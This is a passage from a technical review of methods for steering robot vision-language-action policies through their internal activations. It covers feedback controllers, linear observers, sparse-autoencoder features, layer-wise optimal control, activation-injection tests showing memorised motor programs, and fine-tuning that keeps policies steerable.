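| Constant, $\alpha=10$ | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
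| Constant, $\alpha=20$ | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

A strong constant push clearly does damage, and it did not raise the arm on average. At $\alpha=20$, mean height was below the unsteered level in all four task sets. In Babu and colleagues' example of placing a book in a caddy, constant steering raises the hand without achieving high task success, while feedback raises it and completes the task. But over 20 rollouts of that task, the mean height was 1.16 m with and without steering.

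Babu and colleagues prefer another measure, the area between the hand's path and a height threshold, added up over the run. By this measure, the constant push raised the arm in two of the four task sets. But a failed run probably continues until time is up, which gives it longer to accumulate area. On X-VLA, a different VLA, a constant push nearly quadrupled the area above the threshold. But the mean height fell slightly, as did the height that the hand exceeded only 5% of the time, and completion dropped from 59% to 25%. Longer failed runs would explain all of these results.

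The two feedback controllers preserved task completion on LIBERO but hardly changed height or speed. For PID and speed, a rough calculation suggests that the steering was too weak. The target was 30 cm/s, about 16 cm/s above the average, and $K_P$ was 4. If the controller measured the error in centimetres per second, the proportional term alone would be 64, and the strength would stay at its cap of 20, which ruined nearly every rollout under constant steering. The controller therefore probably used metres per second, where the proportional term is about 0.6 and 20 steps of accumulated error add another 1.6. The total is below 5, and constant steering also had little effect at that strength.

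The choice of units may also have weakened the steering. Babu and colleagues searched for units matching "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and kept the ten with the clearest meanings. Their PID controller applies one strength to all ten. If the ten include both "up" and "down" units, raising the strength pushes the arm in both directions at once. The learned controller can avoid this, but steering height or speed may explain little of its higher completion rate. Its training rewarded finishing each task, so it could have learned to correct the policy's mistakes, much as DSRL does through the noise.

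A test on BridgeData V2 tasks gives better evidence for feedback. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, and completion rose from 40% to 48.9%. A constant push reached 25.2 cm/s, but with only 14.9% completion. The controllers slowed each step only slightly, by about 8% for PID and about 12% for the learned controller.

OpenVLA outputs a displacement at every step, and a longer displacement is a higher commanded speed. A single pass through the network can therefore influence speed, even though it can't measure how fast the arm has been moving. Babu and colleagues argue that speed is harder to steer than height because it depends on several time steps, whereas the policy receives only the current observation. Their reason applies to the robot's actual speed, but not to the commanded speed.

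### The smallest push that moves a readout

Units that favour the word "high" may have little to do with the height of the robot's hand. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from behaviour instead. They record activations along with a quantity that they want to control, such as height or the type of grasp, and fit a linear formula that predicts the quantity from the activations:

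$$\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$$

Here $x$ is the average of a layer's activations over all its tokens, which represent image patches, instruction words and, in some models, joint readings. The fitted $W$ and $b$ form the observer, and $\hat\xi$ is its readout.

Suppose the readout should be $\xi^\star$. Adding a vector $u$ to $x$ changes the readout by $W^\top u$, so the push has to satisfy

$$W^\top u=\delta,\qquad \delta=\xi^\star-\hat\xi$$

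Many pushes do this. The smallest is presumably the least likely to disturb everything else that the layer represents. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|W^\top u|$ can't exceed $\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert$, so every valid push has a length of at least $|\delta|/\lVert W\rVert$. Only a push parallel to $W$ reaches that minimum. Writing $u=cW$ and substituting gives $c\lVert W\rVert^2=\delta$, and therefore

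$$u=\frac{\delta}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W$$

For example, let $W=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,1)$, so the readout is 7. Lowering it to 5 requires $\delta=-2$, so the push is $-\tfrac{2}{25}(3,4)=(-0.24,-0.32)$, which has length 0.4. Changing only the first entry of $x$ would take a push of length 0.67.

The layer holds one vector for each token, but the observer takes only their average as input. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that adding the same $u$ to every token is the smallest total change that moves the average by $u$.

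The target is an interval. If the readout is outside it, the controller moves the readout to the nearer end; otherwise it does nothing. A constant push would move every readout by the same amount, including those already inside the interval, and would leave the most extreme ones outside. This controller takes its feedback from the network's own activations, whereas Babu and colleagues use the robot's measured height or speed.

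This guarantees only that the readout reaches the interval. The observer was trained on activations from the unsteered policy, and a push can produce activations unlike any of those. The readout would then be in the interval, but the robot might do something else, so the method needs to be tested in closed loop. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for a theory to connect the readout to the robot's behaviour. It models the policy's actions as inputs to a physical system and defines the quantity of interest as a function of that system's state.

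### Height limits, grasps and objects

Buurmeijer and colleagues first tested linear observers on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. On held-out data, the observers explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the hand's position but much less of the variance in the next action. The action scores were about a third lower on real-robot data from the DROID dataset than on simulated data. The researchers suggest that policies trained on diverse human demonstrations may represent actions in a more distributed and multimodal way, though recorded human actions are also noisier.

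Buurmeijer and colleagues then pushed the activations in one layer at a time along the observer's direction. Stronger pushes generally produced larger changes in the commanded movement, in both token-based and flow-matching policies. Pushes of a fixed size had less effect in later layers, probably because the activations there are larger. Häon and colleagues had found the later layers more effective, but they chose units by the tokens each unit promoted most, which may be a poor guide to movement in early layers. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead fit a separate observer to each layer.

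The closed-loop tests used frozen versions of π0.5. In the first, a simulated arm had to lift an object by no more than 10 cm, or by at least 20 cm, while carrying it. With steering, the robot kept to the limit much more often, task completion stayed high, and inference was only about 1% slower. Prompting changed little. Choosing the best of up to 100 sampled action chunks took almost seven times as long but kept within each limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts, presumably because the samples seldom contained a movement that met the limit.

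The value vectors of Häon and colleagues met the upper limit in about 74% of these rollouts and the lower limit in none. This suggests that the arm's already high position may not be the only reason their "high" cluster failed on the UR5. On π0.5, the robot could clearly lift higher, but units chosen by their words didn't make it do so.

Clipping the commanded movement directly also worked well for both limits, although the lower one needed a safety margin of 4 cm. Clipping is the simpler method for a plain height limit, but it can't easily express a preference for how the robot grasps an object or which object it picks up. The next four tests covered such choices. The table shows how often the robot took the preferred option, in 100 simulated rollouts for the bottle and 50 rollouts on a real arm for each of the others.

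| Preferred option | Unsteered | Prompting | Value vectors | Observer-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana over a metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass over a plastic bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Grasping the rim and grasping the handle are strictly separate modes, since there is no useful grasp halfway between them. The robot picked up the mug in every rollout under all the methods, so the mug test's percentages are also in-mode success rates for the grasp. About a quarter of the steered mug rollouts still ended with a gripper finger in the coffee. In the last two tests, success meant handling the chosen object, and nobody measured whether the robot completed the blender or oven task.

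The mug test shows that an observer may need little data. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted one to the 50 unsteered rollouts, only seven (14%) of which used the handle. Those seven were essential, because an observer can't learn to recognise the wanted mode from rollouts that contain no examples of it. If a policy never grasps the handle by itself, recording handle grasps by hand might help, but the observer could then pick up differences between human and robot movements instead.

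Timing also limits the method. Early in a run, the activations may not yet show which grasp the robot will use, and once the fingers are around the rim, changing the activations cannot undo the choice. Buurmeijer and colleagues make both points when they define which features a controller can influence.

### Steering by learned features

An observer needs labelled examples of each quantity. Single units need none, but they often mix meanings, because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, its encoder $E$ rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as a longer list of numbers, one per feature, almost all of them zero. Its decoder $D$ rebuilds $x$ from that list. Training minimises

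$$\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert E(x)\rVert_1$$

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them on. This is meant to give each feature one meaning. To steer, an operator can fix one feature at a large value and see what the robot does.

According to Buurmeijer and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and tested features by adding or removing them. Babu and colleagues class an earlier method by Khan and colleagues (2025), which uses sparse directions, among those that keep the steering strength constant. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses features with several dimensions, rather than a single direction, for finer control.

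Learned features still leave open how strongly to push at each moment. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* trains a small steering policy to decide this. The base policy, itself trained by reinforcement learning and not a VLA, flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals without collisions. An SAE rewrites a layer with 30 activations, and the method selects the features that correlate best with the behaviour to be steered. At each step, the steering policy changes every selected feature $\ell_j$ to

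$$\ell'_j=m_j\,\ell_j+c_j$$

The steering policy sets the gain $m_j$ and the offset $c_j$ based on the robot's situation, which can include the positions of its teammates. The decoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the rest of the frozen policy computes the motor commands from them. Reinforcement learning trains the steering policy, with a separate reward for each behaviour.

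The table gives the steering error for three behaviours, averaged over 1,000 simulated environments, with the share of collision-free runs in brackets:

| Behaviour and measure | Unsteered | Offsets only | Gains and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set speed profile: error in m/s | 0.322 (99.0%) | 0.129 (80.6%) | 0.085 (98.7%) |
| Fly in a square: relative error in distances | 0.280 (99.5%) | 0.096 (76.4%) | 0.086 (98.5%) |
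| Avoid cameras: sightings per run | 3,597 (99.1%) | 1,261 (45.8%) | 1,151 (96.5%) |

Gains alone changed little, perhaps partly because a gain can't switch on a feature whose value is zero. Offsets can. Used alone, they steered the robots strongly but caused many more collisions. With both gains and offsets, the robots followed the wanted behaviour most closely and still avoided nearly all collisions. The share of robots that safely reached their goals stayed within about one percentage point of the unsteered policy's share in every task.

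Fixed steering along one SAE direction did much worse. It barely reduced the speed error, to 0.305 m/s, and in the formation task it raised the error to 0.466 and no robot arrived safely. The observer-based method reduced the speed error to 0.294 m/s but also made the formation slightly worse than no steering. A good formation depends on where the other robots are, and neither method had learned from the results of its own edits. Both are adaptations of methods that Swann, Buurmeijer and their colleagues designed for single-robot VLAs, so these results are weak evidence of how well the originals work.

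In another experiment, the steering policy edited all 30 activations directly, without the SAE. Only 12.7% of robots reached their goals safely, compared with 99.4% with the SAE. A poor reconstruction can damage a policy before any steering begins, but passing the activations through the SAE unedited had almost no effect on behaviour. That result comes from a small layer and may not carry over to a large VLA.

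Steering also did better than fine-tuning in the formation task. Fine-tuning the base policy on the same reward, with the same amount of practice, reduced the error only to 0.199 and lowered the share of safe arrivals from 99.7% to 89.0%. Real quadrotors ran the whole steering system on their onboard processors 100 times a second, though the flights are reported only as example trajectories.

The camera task requires more than choosing among a policy's existing modes. The base policy had never encountered cameras and receives no information about them. The steering policy receives that information and uses the activations to give the base policy what is in effect a new instruction. The steering policy is therefore closer to a second controller than to a way of adjusting an existing behaviour, and it needs separate training for every new purpose.

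### Correcting the activations from layer to layer

A push in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) plan their pushes to account for this in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*. World action models are policies that build on a video generator and predict future images as well as actions. The researchers wanted these models to cope with a moved camera, an unusual starting gripper position, or noisy images. Their comparison of constant and feedback-controlled pushes applies to steering in general, although they weren't choosing between modes.

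Averaging the difference in the model's activations between paired normal and disturbed inputs gives a direction from "disturbed" to "normal". A constant push adds a multiple of this direction at every step, whether or not the activations need correcting. The feedback version, WA-LQR, measures how far along the direction the current activations lie and calculates the remaining error.

It then chooses the pushes $u_l$ for all layers $l$ together. With $z_l$ for the error at layer $l$, in a compressed form with few dimensions, it minimises

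$$\sum_{l}\left(z_l^\top Q\,z_l+u_l^\top R\,u_l\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad z_{l+1}=A_l z_l+B_l u_l$$

The first term penalises the remaining error, and the second penalises the size of the pushes. The condition on the right approximates how the error at one layer leads to the error at the next. Engineers call this problem a linear quadratic regulator, and it has an exact solution that a computer can find quickly.

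A simplified case with one layer and one number shows the compromise. If the error is $e$ and a push $u$ reduces it to $e-u$, the cost is $q(e-u)^2+ru^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u=\frac{q}{q+r}\,e$$

When pushing carries no penalty ($r=0$), the controller removes the whole error, as the observer-based method does. When $r=q$, it removes half. The push shrinks to zero as the error does, unlike a constant push.

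Hong and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO tasks with three models. The figures are average completion rates:

| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Constant push | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Moved camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| | Noisy images | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
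| | Noisy images | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Moved camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| | Gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| | Noisy images | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Feedback did better than the constant push in seven of the eight rows. The exception was noise on Cosmos-Policy, where the constant push was ahead by almost nine percentage points. Hong and colleagues think this disturbance separates the activations so clearly that a simple push is enough. Camera noise also tends to stay the same throughout a run, so feedback may have less to adapt to than when an arm moves from open space into a microwave.

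Feedback had a different benefit with LingBot-VA. Neither method helped this model much, but the constant push made it considerably worse with noisy images and a moved camera. WA-LQR stayed within about three percentage points of the unsteered policy in all three rows.

Hong and colleagues had expected LingBot-VA to be hard to steer. Before any steering, they reduced the activations to three dimensions and checked how well a plane could separate normal from disturbed inputs. The separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but weak in LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering tended to help more where the separation was better. They used only three dimensions because some plane can almost always separate a small number of examples in a space with thousands of dimensions, even if the difference means nothing.

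The check also has to cover each new task, because the activations that marked a disturbance differed between tasks. On Cosmos-Policy, Hong and colleagues therefore grouped similar tasks and transferred directions only within a group. Someone who wants to choose between a rim grasp and a handle grasp could run the same check on activations from rollouts of each before building a controller. If a plane can't separate the two sets of activations, pushing them in a single direction is unlikely to switch the grasp.

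## Replaying one task's activations in another scene

When activation steering makes a robot reach for a cup instead of a plate, the policy may have located the cup in the camera image, or it may be repeating a movement to the spot where the cup always stood in the demonstrations. An observer can't tell which if the cup is still in that spot. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to distinguish the two by replacing whole layers of activations with ones recorded during another task, rather than clamping a few units or pushing along one direction.

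### Recording task A and writing it into scene B

The test has three steps:

1. Run the policy on task A until it succeeds, recording the activations of certain layers throughout.
2. Start the policy on task B, with B's camera images and usually B's instruction.
3. At every step $t$, overwrite the same layers with the recording from step $t$ of task A, and let the rest of the network compute the action.

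In symbols, with $H_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ at step $t$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

Grant and colleagues reason that a policy with a concept of the task would move to where scene B requires, while a policy that had stored a path would repeat the movement from scene A.

They applied the test to five VLAs fine-tuned for simulated benchmarks. In π0.5, they overwrote activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The action expert is a smaller network that reads from the vision-language backbone and produces the movement. It processes one vector for each of the 50 future actions in a chunk. These vectors are also called action tokens, but they are continuous, whereas OpenVLA outputs discrete tokens.

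### The override rate and its ties

To score a step, Grant and colleagues compare the steered action with the actions that the policy took in normal runs of A and B. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{steered}},a_t^{A})-\cos(a_t^{\text{steered}},a_t^{B})$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the action is closer to task A. If $\Delta_t$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the step is a tie, and the main metric drops it. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps that favour A:

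$$\text{override rate}=\Pr\bigl[\Delta_t>0.05\;\big|\;|\Delta_t|>0.05\bigr]$$

For example, similarities of 0.70 to A and 0.40 to B count as an override, while 0.52 and 0.50 count as a tie. The version that includes ties is the share of all steps with $\Delta_t>0$. The formula counts steps, but the paper's abstract describes the 99.6% for π0.5 as a share of its 1,968 episodes.

| Model | Override rate, ties dropped | Ties included | Share of ties |
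|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 60.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | no tie band |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 5.6% (hand velocity) |

Ties make no difference for π0.5 but a large one for X-VLA, where the 99.8% applies to only 40% of the steps. GR00T has only 5.6% ties, so most of its drop must come from a change in what was measured. Its second figure compares the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commanded action, and covers 180 episodes instead of 270. An operator would care more about the hand's movement, which seldom resembled task A.

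The two lowest rates are also averages of very different results. GR00T's 57.0% combines 85.6%, 52.2% and 33.3% on three sets of tasks. SmolVLA's rate combines 78.6% for injections into the action expert with 25.6% for injections into the vision-language model. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks alternate. However, their code could overwrite only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, so a weaker intervention may explain some of the resistance.

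An override does not mean the robot completed a task. On π0.5, the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of the episodes, and when it moved objects, they were B's. A random vector of the same size as the recording also made the robot fail at task B. But its override rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the recording's content matters.

The metric is a weaker measure of whether the robot follows A's path from start to finish. Grant and colleagues compared whole paths in 338 of the π0.5 episodes, allowing for differences in speed. The path was closer to A's in 87.0% of them, but in only 45.8% of the 24 episodes with long tasks. They also shuffled the recording's steps, which should destroy any orderly movement. The override rate fell from 100% to 87.0% on one version of π0.5 and to between 70% and 72% on three others. Much of the rate must therefore come from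 the general direction of A's actions rather than their order.

### Reaching for an object that has moved

The physical test used a UR10e arm and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The model completed 160 of 210 trials without steering. Grant and colleagues chose two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected activations from each task into the other.

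| | Stacking injected, toy instruction | Toy injected, stacking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| No injection | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random vectors of equal size | 0/25 | 1/23 |

The table counts the trials in which the robot completed the injected task. In the other eight toy trials, the arm also started towards the toy but failed to grip it. The usual test of steering is whether the robot switched to the selected behaviour, and by that test the method worked very well.

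Then Grant and colleagues moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, 25 in each direction, the arm went to the old position. If nothing was there, the gripper closed anyway. When the two blocks had changed places, the robot stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. A displacement of about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

The robot can therefore switch to the selected behaviour but ignore where objects are. Evaluators can't detect this if they leave every object where it stood during the recording. An arm that doesn't respond to a moved block may miss its grasp, and presumably wouldn't respond to a person's hand in its way either, although nobody tested it with an obstacle.

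### Why the arm ignored the camera

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs store tasks as "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. The injection experiments are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the numbers, because of where the recorded activations enter the network.

As *π0.5* (2025) explains, the action expert receives the partly denoised actions and outputs the flow-matching velocity. Overwriting its last layers fixes that velocity almost completely. Let $V_A$ be the sum of all the velocity steps in the recording and $\varepsilon_A$ the noise that the recorded chunk started from. The recorded chunk was

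$$a_A=\varepsilon_A+V_A$$

With the recorded velocities and new starting noise $\varepsilon_B$, the policy instead produces

$$a=\varepsilon_B+V_A=a_A+(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A)$$

If the noise is also the same, the bracketed term is zero and the policy outputs the recorded chunk exactly. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. In two draws of new noise, the errors had lengths of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action itself. On the physical arm, such errors weakened the override and disturbed the gripper, so the physical tests reused the recorded noise.

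So the arm was playing back recorded commands. Any flow-matching policy would do the same under this intervention, even one that locates objects perfectly, because almost nothing computed from the new camera image can reach the output. The 50 out of 50 result was therefore close to certain in advance. It shows the effect of completely overwriting activations at the end of the network, but not how the policy represents a task when it runs normally. Without the injected activations, the same policy reached for the displaced object.

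Other results have the same problem. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations and found an override in all 54 episodes at each dataset size. They take this as evidence that scarce data doesn't cause the binding, and they predict that more diverse demonstrations would weaken the binding. But if the overwrite dictates the action, the override rate should be near 100% whatever the policy was trained on.

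A partial overwrite is more informative because the live activations still contribute. Grant and colleagues blended the two:

$$h=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}}+\alpha\,h_{A}$$

They ran 35 episodes at each strength, using seven pairs of tasks.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Episodes closer to task A | Task B completed | Mean similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97% | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 54% | 0.48 |
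| 0.5 | 97% | 9% | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 14% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 0.55 |

Overwriting at quarter strength mostly damaged task B without producing task A. At half strength, the movement switched almost completely to task A's. At higher strengths it became less similar to A's again, probably because stronger overwriting leaves the denoiser less able to remove the mismatched noise, which these runs did not control. A fairer test of stored coordinates, which none of the experiments ran, would move the objects at half strength, when the policy could still correct its path.

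### Other signs of memorised positions

Better evidence comes from policies running without injection. On LIBERO-PRO's tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 failed on 25 consecutive random seeds, each of which set the starting layout. It succeeded on 23 and 20 seeds in the two neighbouring blocks of 25. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23 of the 25 seeds where π0.5 failed, so the layouts weren't impossible.

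*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) similarly concludes that the related policy π0 relies on memorised demonstration paths rather than a concept of objects or goals. Yet blending the internal text representations of two tasks let π0 combine parts of their paths to complete tasks that nobody had demonstrated. Memorised movements can therefore be useful for steering, provided that the objects are close to where they were in the demonstrations.

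A policy's features may also provide a way to measure how much of it is memorised. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts SAE features by how many episodes activate them and by how often, how long and how strongly they activate. Some respond only to particular episodes, objects or fragments of a path, while others respond to a phase such as grasping across many episodes. An operator could use these categories to avoid steering with features specific to one recorded scene. They would still need to test a feature's effect by moving the object and running the robot, because the categories describe when a feature is active, not what it causes.

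This evidence comes from particular fine-tuned policies. Grant and colleagues compare architectures only in simulation, and their physical experiment covers one policy and one pair of tasks. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish positions fixed in the workspace from positions relative to the rest of the scene, because they never moved the whole scene together. The UR10e policy can follow a displaced object, so dependence on old positions varies even among versions of π0.5.

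### Choosing the goal and producing the movement

Grant and colleagues propose that the vision-language part selects the goal, while the action expert holds the coordinates and produces the movement. This distinction could help an operator decide where to intervene to change the goal without cutting the robot off from its cameras.

In SmolVLA, injecting another task's activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language part usually left the arm stalled until time ran out. Linear readouts of the robot's state reached 58% of the accuracy possible with the true state when taken from the action expert, compared with 13% from the vision-language part.

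For goals, the corresponding evidence comes from π0.5, and the gap is smaller. A classifier identified the goal with 68.9% accuracy from the last layer of the vision-language part (76.4% from its best layer) and 62.6% from the last layer of the action expert, so the action expert evidently contains considerable information about the goal too.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the goal. In scenes with several possible tasks, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They edited one layer in the vision-language part to restore the activations the true instruction would have produced there. One edit overwrote the activations at the instruction's positions with their averages from runs with the true instruction. Another added the average difference in activations between true and filler instructions, computed separately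 for each position. The simplest added the same direction at every position. The table gives the share of rollouts that completed the chosen task.

| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler, no edit | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Activations overwritten | 91% | 88% | – | – | – |
| Difference added by position | – | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
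| Single direction added | 75% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Random push of equal size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

Unlike the override rates, these are in-mode success rates, and the edit leaves the action expert free to respond to the current images. The 75% from adding one direction on π0.5 is therefore more useful for steering than the 99.6% override. The edit had to be made early in the vision-language part, where it worked at layers 2 and 5. An earlier pilot had shown no effect at layers 9 and 13.

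OpenVLA-OFT, which runs images, instruction and actions through one network, barely responded. SmolVLA needed a different change at each position, so a single direction failed at every strength. Anyone moving a steering method to another VLA has to check both the layer and the form of the edit.

The edits have been tested only on tasks the policy already does when instructed, in the scenes where the recordings were made. They supplied a missing instruction and didn't have to override a conflicting one. An operator who can type the right instruction gains nothing from them. The method would be more valuable for modes that are hard to describe in words, such as a particular grasp, but these experiments didn't test any. Running the same edits with displaced objects would show whether changing the goal early avoids the playback problem.

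However, a typed instruction doesn't always change what the policy does. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. A readout from late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the network encoded this information, but it didn't control the action. Language mattered most when the scene didn't determine the goal. With an empty instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 31.6% of rollouts when the objects largely identified the task, but in only 5.8% when one scene allowed several goals.

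### Damage from sparse autoencoders

Passing activations through an SAE barely harmed the small quadrotor policy. Large VLAs are more fragile, as Grant and colleagues found using more than 520 SAEs. Most of these SAEs kept the 64 strongest features and set the rest to zero.

The experiment compared SAEs that rebuild each action token separately with SAEs that rebuild only their average and copy it to every position. The table gives task completion rates without steering.

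| Model | No SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

On π0.5, the averaging SAEs had an $R^2$ above 0.95, yet they disabled the policy almost completely. $R^2$, the usual measure of accuracy, is the share of the activations' variance that an SAE reproduces. If, for example, 96% of the variance is common to all 50 tokens and 4% separates the approach from the grasp and the release, an SAE can reach an $R^2$ of 0.96 while erasing every difference between the stages of the movement, and only a closed-loop test will reveal the loss.

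Keeping the tokens separate does not help every model, since X-VLA did much better with averaging. Sparsity, which is meant to make features readable, can also damage the policy. In a smaller test on π0.5 with separate tokens, completion was 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, and the latter was almost the same as without an SAE.

Part of the damage comes from replacing the original activations with the SAE's imperfect copy. Adding only the change to the original activations preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. In one test setting per model, with averaged tokens, this raised completion from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. Grant and colleagues have no such result for π0.5. The original OpenVLA, which uses discrete action tokens, is especially sensitive. Inserting an SAE anywhere except the last layer reduced its success to zero, because a small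 error can change which token it picks, and each wrong token affects the next.

Single features were also poor controls. Grant and colleagues switched off one feature associated with a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", and measured success on a task. Depending on the model, this changed nothing in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. The figure was 54% for π0.5, probably because several features carry the same concept. But at most depths of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action network, at least 40% of the features tested this way lowered success by 50 percentage points or more when switched off. A useful control would moderately change how the policy acts, but switching off a feature seems mostly to either have no effect or disable the policy. On GR00T, switching features off only early in a run lowered success by 29.7 points, nearly as much as switching them off throughout,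 so even a brief edit can cause failures if it comes at the wrong moment.

### Keeping a policy steerable through fine-tuning

If fine-tuning ties a policy to its demonstrations, changing the training may help. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task and then changed only the instruction. A policy trained to put the right-hand cup in a box kept taking that cup when told to take the left one. They call this lock-in and distinguish fixation on trained objects from fixation on trained positions.

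Their method, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the visual encoder, the part that turns images into features:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\lVert\theta_v-\theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_v$ stands for the encoder's current weights and $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ for those before fine-tuning. A larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer together.

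The other part is steering proper. At each denoising step, the policy computes one velocity for the trained instruction, $v_{\text{old}}$, and one for the new instruction, $v_{\text{new}}$. The chunk then follows

$$v=v_{\text{old}}+w\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})$$

With $w=1$, this is the ordinary response to the new instruction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the responses to the old and new instructions. Suppose the sideways velocity is 1.0 to the right under the old instruction and 0.8 under the new one. At $w=1$ the robot still goes right, but at $w=10$ the velocity becomes $1.0+10(-0.2)=-1.0$ and the robot goes left. The method can thus recover a preference that the policy has retained but that is too weak to control the movement. It needs two passes through the policy per step, and someone has to supply both instructions in advance.

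Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task. Half of the tasks were in simulation and half were on a real arm. The table combines their results by type of change. The door task, in which the robot must open the door with the named label, tests objects and positions together.

| | New object (60 trials) | New position (60) | New door label (20) | Objects moved (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLock | 92% | 63% | 65% | 78% |
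| Without guidance | 83% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Without the penalty | 30% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Visual encoder frozen | 72% | 35% | 20% | 50% |

In the last column, limiting how much fine-tuning changed the visual encoder raised success with moved objects from 33% to about 80%, so at least some of the dependence on memorised positions comes from how developers fine-tune. Freezing the encoder entirely helped less, presumably because it also needs to adapt somewhat to the new task. More data did not fully solve the problem. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the large DROID dataset took the left cup in 11 of 20 trials, about what switching at random would give, and never opened the correct door.

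Grant and colleagues disagree with Huang and colleagues about the cause. They argue that the fault is in the action pathway, not the visual encoder, because their readouts still identify the prompt almost perfectly. But a readout can do this from the prompt's words alone, even if the policy can no longer connect "left cup" to the correct part of the image. The DeLock results suggest that both groups may be partly right. Protecting the visual encoder was nearly enough for new objects, but new positions also required a correction to the denoising, which is on the action side.

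The penalty has to be in place before fine-tuning starts. Guidance alone looks unpromising for a policy already fine-tuned without the penalty, since it failed in all 80 trials with a new position or door label.

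## Switching modes in the middle of a movement

Most of the tests so far used one mode for the whole run. In practice, a person may change their mind when the arm is halfway to the plate. The policy must then start the new mode from a position that may never occur in its demonstrations of that mode. For example, the gripper may be holding another object, or the wrist may be turned the wrong way. A policy can also make unwanted switches between modes, because it draws new noise for every action chunk.

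### Jumps between one chunk and the next

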